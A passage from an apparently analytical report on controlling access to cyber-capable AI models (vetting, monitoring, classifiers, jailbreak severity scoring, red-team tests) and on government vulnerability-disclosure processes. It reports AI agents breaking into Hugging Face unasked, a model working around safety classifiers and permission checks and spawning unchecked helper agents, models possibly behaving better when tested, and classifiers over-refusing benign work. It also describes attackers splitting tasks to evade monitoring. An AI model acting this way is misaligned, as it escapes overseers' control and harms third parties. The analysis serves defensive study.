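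Persona, an identity-verification company, then runs the check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those banks use, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Anthropic asks for a physical photo ID, a description of the applicant's security work, and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days.

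These steps make it harder to open many accounts under false names or to use a stolen account, but a criminal with a genuine passport and a security key can still pass them. Both companies limit the damage by keeping individuals out of the upper tiers, although OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception.

### Applying as an organisation

An organisation first fills in a form telling OpenAI about its security work and what it wants to use the model for. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then emails the organisation's contact to verify that the business is real, and OpenAI decides whether the organisation is suitable and for which tier. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

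After a customer is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, so a company with thousands of staff doesn't have to give all of them access. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red. When a customer's own software connects to that model, OpenAI by default accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

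Anthropic asks every organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number, and asks applicants to Red Team Access for much more. A company with its own team of testers must show that it runs a serious security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must also provide some evidence of the testers' skill, such as professional certificates or published research.

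A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with any one of several proofs, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly, employ at least two certified testers and supply recent evidence of work for a client.

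The CVE credit looks like the weakest of these proofs. It used to show that a firm had a scarce skill. Models on general sale can now find flaws cheaply, so a front company might earn a credit with little expertise. Being registered for a year would also be easy for an intelligence service that plans ahead. Anthropic does say that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic may refuse a company even if its papers are genuine. An earlier version of its rules, also from October, lists possible reasons. Anthropic weighs the chance that the company would pass the capability to somebody else, or that a government could force the company to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police, though exploit brokers usually treat such customers as the most legitimate. Governments' own testing teams can still apply for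 Red Team Access.

Many of the security requirements rely on customers to attest that they comply, for example that they have done background checks or control their employees' devices. A dishonest or careless customer could attest falsely. Anthropic's software enforces some other rules directly. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit.

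### What approval changes

In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests for Red customers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% for Blue customers and 1.5% for the public.

Blue access makes so little difference on this test because it removes only the outer filters, and the model underneath still refuses. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a tool to get around a Mac's password protection and read the browser's stored cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without the filters. A tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could also use it.

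The test measures whether a model is willing to answer and does not check whether its answers work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding serious new flaws and at turning known flaws into exploits. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better vulnerability reports and did best on a harder test of building browser exploits when each attempt had the usual limit of 300 steps. A Red customer therefore gets some extra skill, but the larger change is that the model stops refusing. This makes approving a Red customer much more consequential than approving a Blue one.

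OpenAI has GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol refuse fewer requests from Blue customers, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the same safeguards for them as for the public. A hospital security team with only Blue access has to choose between an older model that will help with more of its work and a stronger one that refuses more often.

### What approved customers may do

Both companies allow work on a customer's own systems. OpenAI also lets customers test other people's systems with explicit permission. Its rules forbid compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the owner agreed to. A permitted network scan can therefore become forbidden when the contract for the test expires. OpenAI usually cannot see the contract, so it relies largely on what the customer declares.

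Anthropic prohibits some activities in all of its tiers, whatever permission the customer has. These include mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service until it stops working, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this rule will catch only attackers who state one.

Security firms, whose business is working for clients, need further permission to use cyber models in that work. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access, building it into a product or using it for anyone outside their own organisation. Firms that want to do so must join OpenAI's partner programme, which covers client services as well as products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Anthropic reviews each service separately, including managed services, in which the security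 firm's staff run the model and the client sees only the finished work.

These rules address a problem that the exploit trade never solved, which is that an approved customer may be acting for a hidden one. If the security firm's staff control every request, an outsider cannot simply borrow the firm's account. But the staff could still carry out an attack for a client who lied about owning the target, so the firm has to check its clients as carefully as the AI company checked the firm.

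### How many bad buyers get through

A check can be quite accurate and still admit some attackers and refuse many honest people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply for access and 50 of them plan to misuse it. The seller's check refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

| Applicants | Number | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 45 | 5 |
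| Honest | 9,950 | 995 | 8,955 |

About 96% of the people refused are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A stricter check might stop 98% of the malicious applicants and let in only one. But if it also refused 30% of the honest ones, it would turn away 2,985 defenders. The seller would be refusing another 1,990 honest people to keep out four more attackers. That could be worthwhile if one attacker might shut down a power grid, but it might not be if the most an attacker could do is deface a few websites.

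Allowing repeated applications lets more malicious applicants through. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. If each of the 50 malicious applicants tried five times, and each check had an independent 90% chance of catching them, about 20 would get in. A reviewer who sees the earlier refusals should catch more of them, but an attacker can also return with a new company and better papers.

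OpenAI's check has already failed. The company found what it calls a technical issue in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from the people affected and made them apply again. It apologised and said the error was its own. The need to reapply suggests that some people had been approved without a proper check, though OpenAI has not said that any of them misused the model.

### Watching customers after the sale

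Monitoring gives the seller many more chances to catch attackers after it has reviewed their applications. Suppose each of the five admitted attackers sends 100 harmful requests, and an automated monitor has only a 5% chance of noticing each one. The probability that it flags any given attacker at least once is above 99%.

Honest customers also set off alarms. If each of the 8,955 sends 100 requests and the monitor wrongly flags one request in a thousand, it produces roughly 900 false alarms and 25 true ones. Reviewing every alarm would be slow, but the true ones come from just five accounts. If reviewers looked only at accounts with three or more flags, they would find about four of the five attackers and investigate only one or two honest customers.

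Real monitoring is harder than this because false alarms aren't spread evenly across accounts. A penetration tester sends attack-like requests all day, so the accounts with the most flags may belong to the busiest legitimate testers. Attackers also try to look harmless. But the example shows why the seller needs each account's history and not just its latest request.

Anthropic faced this problem before the present schemes existed. In November 2025 it disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Its operators posed as security testers and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September, investigated for about ten days and banned the accounts it identified.

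Those operators used a product on general sale, so they did not have to prove that they worked for a security firm. Red Team Access would have required evidence, but a state-backed group has the money to set up a firm that can provide it. Monitoring detected the campaign only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

Anthropic now requires members of its programme to let it store their requests and the model's answers for a time, which is known as data retention. Automated systems flag possible misuse and, by default, people review the flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which many companies use Claude, does not yet support this human review. For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations it has already exempted from the usual data retention.

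These exemptions are a weak point in the monitoring. Organisations that have one for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can also use the programme's models for internal work without having their data stored, which presumably leaves reviewers with less to examine if they become suspicious later. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data must request this, and for GPT-6 Cyber they generally also need a control called Private Safety Processing.

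Customers have good reason to want such exemptions because stored records may describe their unfixed security flaws, and a thief who broke into the AI company could steal many customers' records at once. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would avoid gathering it all in one place. Whether reviewers could still investigate an uncooperative customer would depend on what access Anthropic kept.

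### Losing access

A customer can lose access without doing anything malicious. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's Blue access if the person removes their last approved security key, turns off the required account protection or moves to a plan that doesn't qualify. Correcting the problem does not automatically restore access. Someone who lost it over account security has to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still refuse.

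Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can remove a firm for serving clients without approval, for example. By narrowing access, Anthropic could stop a firm from building exploits but still let it investigate break-ins.

OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or tell the applicant why it failed. In the invented example, this would affect most of the 995 honest people refused. An auditor with confidential access to the evidence could also hear their appeals.

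Closing an account also works only if the seller knows who is using it. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April, reportedly through a contractor's access, never went through a customer check. Limits on where a login works are more useful against this kind of intrusion. OpenAI's list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would block many people who had stolen only a credential, and Anthropic's requirement that Red Team customers use company-controlled devices might do the same. But these rules apply to customers, and they would have helped in April only if Anthropic had applied them to its own contractors.

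### An honest user with a disobedient agent

Checks on buyers are designed to catch people with bad intentions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to, so a check of the user's identity would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved and that it did not plan to release the models that were.

The incident matters for approved customers because they use models with fewer safeguards. A tester might ask an agent to find a way into a client's payroll system, and the agent might break in through a supplier that never agreed to the test because that route is easiest. The tester would then be responsible for an attack on a company they never meant to target.

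OpenAI advises customers to run such agents in an isolated environment, away from the open internet and from systems that hold sensitive data. It also advises them to specify which systems an agent may touch and to enforce those limits with software permissions. OpenAI encourages customers of Codex, its programming tool, to use a mode called auto-review, which examines any action that needs extra permission before the agent carries it out and can block one that looks destructive.

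In August OpenAI "strongly" encouraged auto-review but did not require it, even though it was about to require hardware keys for individuals. Its rules were stricter about stolen accounts than about agents that exceed their instructions. This difference makes practical sense because the same login rule works for everyone, while the right limits on an agent depend on the job. A seller could still require isolation by default for its strongest models and make customers justify each exception.

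OpenAI has also tried to solve the problem through training. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as staying within the scope researchers set. At the 0.07% rate from OpenAI's test with off-limits targets, 100,000 similar runs without special safety instructions would include about 70 violations. Ordinary jobs may prompt fewer violations than a test designed to provoke them, but they may also include situations the test did not cover.

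With the safety instructions, OpenAI saw no violations. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the general model underneath GPT-6 Cyber, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advises reading such results alongside evidence on whether the model can tell it is being tested, because a model that can tell may behave better in tests than with customers.

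## Blocking dangerous requests and selling results instead of access

Customer checks cannot prevent misuse of a model that anyone may buy. A company selling a model to the public can block dangerous requests no matter who sends them. It can also sell the model's results without giving customers access to the model. Anthropic does both. It sells Claude Fable to the public with dangerous requests blocked, and it runs a scanning product on Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model.

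### How Fable blocks a request

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, screens requests in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a small detector, called a probe, that screens all traffic by examining the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a safety classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier partly on attacks that its automated testers had generated, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

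The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything about security. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked cybersecurity request normally goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

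The classifiers fired consistently during Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers nothing that Opus 4.8 doesn't. But attackers can get some help from Opus 4.8, whose dual-use abilities CyberScoop describes as impressive but not unique.

### Four categories of request

In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block, divided into four categories.

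| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
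| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, investigating break-ins, analysing malware | Allow |

Defenders use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but Anthropic thinks these help attackers far more. The high-risk category includes the daily work of professional testers. A classifier cannot reliably determine from a request who is doing the work or whether they have permission, so Fable blocks honest testers along with attackers, and the testers have to apply for vetted access.

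*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes judging requests by their content, but would let organisations adjust how strict the policy is. That could suit a company that controls its own staff's access. On a public product, attackers would choose the loosest setting.

Anthropic has since loosened one of its restrictions by letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers receive, because attackers more often have only those.

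Anthropic's test results give some support for letting users search for flaws but blocking them from building exploits. In a test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and the weaker Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Giving the public the stronger model therefore seemed to add little to their ability to find flaws, but would have added a lot to their ability to build exploits.

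The distinction between source code and binaries works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. The stronger model's advantage at finding flaws may also be growing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in a November test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. If that gap widens, Anthropic will have less reason to let everyone use the stronger model to search for flaws.

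### The safety margin

A classifier can only estimate how dangerous a request is, so the seller has to decide how high the estimate must be before a request is blocked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier rates each request from 0 to 100 for danger. If the seller blocks everything above 60, it misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and blocks 500 of 100,000 harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 30, it misses only 5 harmful requests but blocks 6,000 harmless ones. The 5,500 additional harmless requests are in what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

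The margin also reduces the damage from jailbreaks, because some unlock only requests inside it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these minor and distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 on 30 June, the day before it restored public access. It had just added a classifier that blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had led to that month's government order. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

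### Complaints from security workers

At launch, Fable 5 blocked many requests that Anthropic classes as benign. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said just asking for secure code could set off the safeguards. longform.social relayed early tests suggesting the classifiers might be detecting cybersecurity in general instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones.

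The safeguards also affected programmers outside security. *False Positives* describes fallbacks on routine work in C, C++ and Rust, languages often used for software that works closely with hardware. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could trigger them, though "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust. The later Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

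In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the wide margin. He argues that Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos to everyone, so the public's alternative to Fable was using Opus for everything. A user who gets Opus for 5% of requests is still better off. This argument is convincing for most customers but less so for security workers, who may get Opus for much of their work.

The number of blocks has fallen. Kelly quotes Anthropic as saying that users of its programming agent would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, cyber blocks fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2. If both reductions applied to the same work, about 16% of the original blocks would remain.

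But a lower count can come from more accurate classifiers, looser rules or a change in who uses the model. Some of the first reduction probably came from allowing searches of source code. The count also falls when security workers give up on Fable, because they no longer set off its classifiers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, but still tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work. It charges for some requests that it blocks before the model starts to answer, but only in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

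### Rating a jailbreak

Jailbreaks range from those that get a model to repeat textbook material to those that could help someone attack a bank. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to give companies and governments common terms for discussing how serious a jailbreak is. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

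| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
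| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

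Anthropic illustrates the rule about existing tools with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and dangerous. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

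This rule stops officials from treating every jailbreak as an emergency. But if a rival releases a strong model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable that offers the same help scores lower, even though attackers have become more dangerous. The scale measures only how much one jailbreak adds, so a government also needs to track what attackers can do with everything already available. Companies and governments would also have to agree on which tools count as widely available, because a broad definition could reduce a serious finding's score to zero.

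### Tests of the safeguards

In Anthropic's own robustness test, an AI attacker without safeguards can call the protected model up to 400 times. The attacker learns when a request has been blocked and can go back and try again. An automated check confirms whether the attacker reached a harmful goal. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

Three outside firms also tested Fable 5.1. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios and got useful information from 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had earlier tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

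These results are good, but they cannot rule out rare failures. Even if 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts had all been independent attempts, zero successes would still be compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,200. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 prompts could expect four or five successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures, although monitoring may catch them first.

In the most informative test, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for published vulnerabilities and never got a complete working one from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be ordinary repair work. In the other ten, Fable had given only help that Anthropic's policy allows, but four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done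 about as well without Fable. The four cases matter little if that is right, but if it is wrong, Fable's permitted answers gave real help to attacks that its classifiers never checked as a whole.

The model can also get around controls. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, together with a few in which the model launched helper agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

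### Selling a patch or an alert

With results-only access, a customer can't ask for an exploit. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, has used Mythos since August. After a company's administrator turns the product on, a user chooses a repository, the store that holds a program's code. Mythos searches it and returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. To work on a fix interactively, the user switches to whichever ordinary Claude model the company already has. A person must approve every patch. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use the product without passing the checks for direct access to Mythos.

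Security firms are building similar products. Anthropic describes interfaces that run Mythos in the background on one defined task, with further measures to keep it within that task. Customers cannot redirect the model from scanning code to breaking into a live network. They also have far fewer chances to try jailbreaks, though they still choose the code the model reads.

Some results are much more useful to attackers than others. An alert about a stolen password is of little use against other companies, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build exploits from a flaw report or a patch. In one of its tests, Mythos 5.1 received vulnerable versions of Chrome's V8 engine along with the patches, and produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. A Claude Security customer can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw report into an exploit, but could give the report to another model or a skilled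 person.

This matters most when the code belongs to someone else. Anthropic says that Claude Security scans "code you own", but its August announcement doesn't describe any check of ownership. Ownership would be hard to check for open-source software, because anyone may copy a project into their own repository. Many companies also have good reason to scan open-source code they depend on. A dishonest customer could scan the same code and receive a list of zero-days.

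A seller could compare each submitted repository with public projects and send serious findings in matching code to the maintainers first. OpenAI's scheme with Trail of Bits already sends its findings to maintainers. For private code, the seller could require customers to prove they control the original repository, for instance by making a small change to it on request, which someone with only a stolen copy couldn't do.

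### Measurements that would show whether the controls work

A classifier could bring its rate of missed attacks to zero by blocking every request, or its rate of false refusals to zero by blocking none. Either rate means little alone, so companies would have to publish both for the same version and settings. Anthropic's classifiers already get top marks on the company's own set of harmful examples, so that set can no longer be used to detect an improvement or a small decline.

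Testers could settle the question that Trajectory Labs' test left open by giving some teams only a weaker model and others the same model plus Fable. Suppose each group attempted 100 exploits. If the group without Fable completed 20 and the group with it completed 22, Fable would have added little. If the group with Fable completed 60, Fable's permitted answers would be helping attackers a great deal, even if no single answer broke a rule.

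Auditors could test results-only products in a similar way. They could submit copies of other people's software, count how often the seller gave them the findings, and measure how much faster a skilled team built exploits with the reports than without them.

False refusals are easier for outsiders to measure than dangerous requests that get through. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, put harmless academic questions to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and counted how many the classifier blocked. The same method would work with real tasks from hospital security teams or open-source maintainers. But seconds0 warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so any published rate may soon be out of date. Auditors would need to repeat the tests for both errors whenever Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

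## Secrecy or disclosure: how governments decide about the flaws they know

Governments faced a similar choice long before AI models could find flaws. An intelligence agency that discovers a vulnerability can tell the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy. Schneier wrote in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014) that the NSA "can play either defense or offense". It can't do both with the same flaw, because a patch also protects the people the agency spies on.

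An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a known flaw or keep it secret. It is named for the interests, or "equities", that each agency has in the outcome. A central worry about letting governments license cyber models is how officials will handle a hacking capability that they want to use themselves, and these procedures offer some of the best evidence on that question.

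### The origin of the American process

In the early 2000s the NSA's director decided which flaws to disclose. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* describes a strong internal process at the agency, but other departments had no formal part in it. In 2010 the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to include them, and kept its existence secret. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agencies did not follow the process for the first three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told her that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

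In 2013 a presidential review group recommended that the government generally make sure zero-days are "quickly blocked", as Schneier recalls in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic, and had used it for spying. The Director of National Intelligence's office denied this and publicly revealed the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a review process it described as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

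Later that month Daniel published a White House statement listing the questions officials ask before they keep a flaw secret. He argued that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not serve national security, but that disclosing every flaw would deprive the country of important intelligence. He also said he had "reinvigorated" the process, Reuters reported. A lawsuit forced the government to release the original charter in 2016, and the government published a revised one in November 2017.

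### How the board decides

The revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), gives the decision to a board of ten federal departments and offices, with no members from outside the government. The members are the Defense Department, whose delegation includes the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, the CIA, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA also runs the secretariat, which keeps the records and is supposed to stay neutral.

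An agency that finds a zero-day submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and say whether they agree. Any that disagree have seven more to reach a compromise with the agency that found the flaw. The board meets monthly and tries to reach consensus, and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

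If the board chooses disclosure, the finder normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year, or at once if an agency discovers attackers using the flaw. The board can also choose an option in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or advising some organisations on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw.

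The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* fact sheet groups the board's questions under four headings. The defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to discover the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh what attackers would learn from it. The intelligence questions include how valuable the flaw is and whether the agency could get the same information another way. The last two groups concern relations with companies and with other countries.

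The charter gives no formula for weighing the answers against each other. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft finds it hard to judge the risk of many flaws, because it can't trace every medical device or banking machine that contains its code.

Agencies can exempt from the board's review flaws that they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from foreign governments on similar terms. A classified annex describes the exempt categories. Agencies must still report each exempt flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they hold. Zetter explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have, which are among the most dangerous to leave unfixed.

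### What the published figures show

The government has published figures for only one year. In the year to September 2023, it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The board had decided in an earlier year to keep ten of these secret. The law also requires the office to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the makers later patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

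Officials have said in the past that the board discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held in 2023, the board kept only about four secret. But the percentage leaves out every exempt flaw, and it counts a minor bug the same as a flaw that lets attackers into millions of computers. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the NSA held dozens of zero-days, while most of his audience expected hundreds or thousands (Fortune, 2016). The agency does not publish a count, so Healey used interviews, public documents and budgets.

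Congress has put only the reporting requirement into law. A president can change the rest, as long as the intelligence committees are told. Healey told Zetter that the Trump administration might reverse the default, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it.

### Britain, Canada and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process in November 2018. It also starts from a presumption of disclosure. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees disputed decisions, so a defender has more influence than in the American system. But one intelligence agency runs the process, whereas the American board includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury. Canada's electronic intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment,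 likewise leaves the decision to its own experts, under a framework it has published.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rule encourages but does not require independent researchers to report to the ministry. It generally bars them from publishing details before a patch exists, and from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

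Officials can therefore learn about a flaw well before most companies could fix it. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba for not promptly telling it about Log4Shell. An Alibaba engineer had found the flaw and told the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see which reports reached the hackers. The American process, by contrast, covers flaws that the government finds, buys or receives from partners, and does not require companies to report their own.

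### EternalBlue

The best-known example used to argue against keeping flaws secret is EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA built for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It let an attacker without a password run code on any unpatched computer that accepted file-sharing connections. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gained valuable intelligence. They also said some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

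In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it understood what the thieves had, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and, as The Century Foundation notes, hit British hospitals especially hard. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

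Organisations had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya. Many organisations test updates before installing them, and hospitals often depend on equipment whose manufacturer has to approve any change. Some victims still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing free patches, but most infected machines ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected, so it could spread from a single unpatched machine to patched ones.

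If the NSA had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, users would have had years to update. Some would still have been exposed, and the agency would have lost the intelligence. But the agency's reason for keeping the flaw depended on secrecy, which a theft ended without anyone rediscovering the flaw. The 2017 charter's criteria include how likely attackers are to "discover or acquire knowledge of" a flaw, which covers theft, but an agency judging its own security has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

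### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the revised charter, called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" in a statement that Sauter (2017) reprinted in *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*. He argued that other countries would not disclose the flaws they knew about, and that American disclosures were unlikely to "close the same holes they exploit". The second point depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. If they rarely do, keeping a flaw secret exposes the public to little extra danger, and disclosing it does little to disarm an enemy.

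Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. They found that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They estimated that someone else independently found 15 to 20% of them within a year.

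The difference builds up over time. If others find a fraction r of the remaining flaws each year, the share still private after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 5.7% a year, about 75% are still private after five years (0.943^5). The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show the effect of much faster rediscovery.

| Found by others each year | Still private after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
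|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% (invented) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

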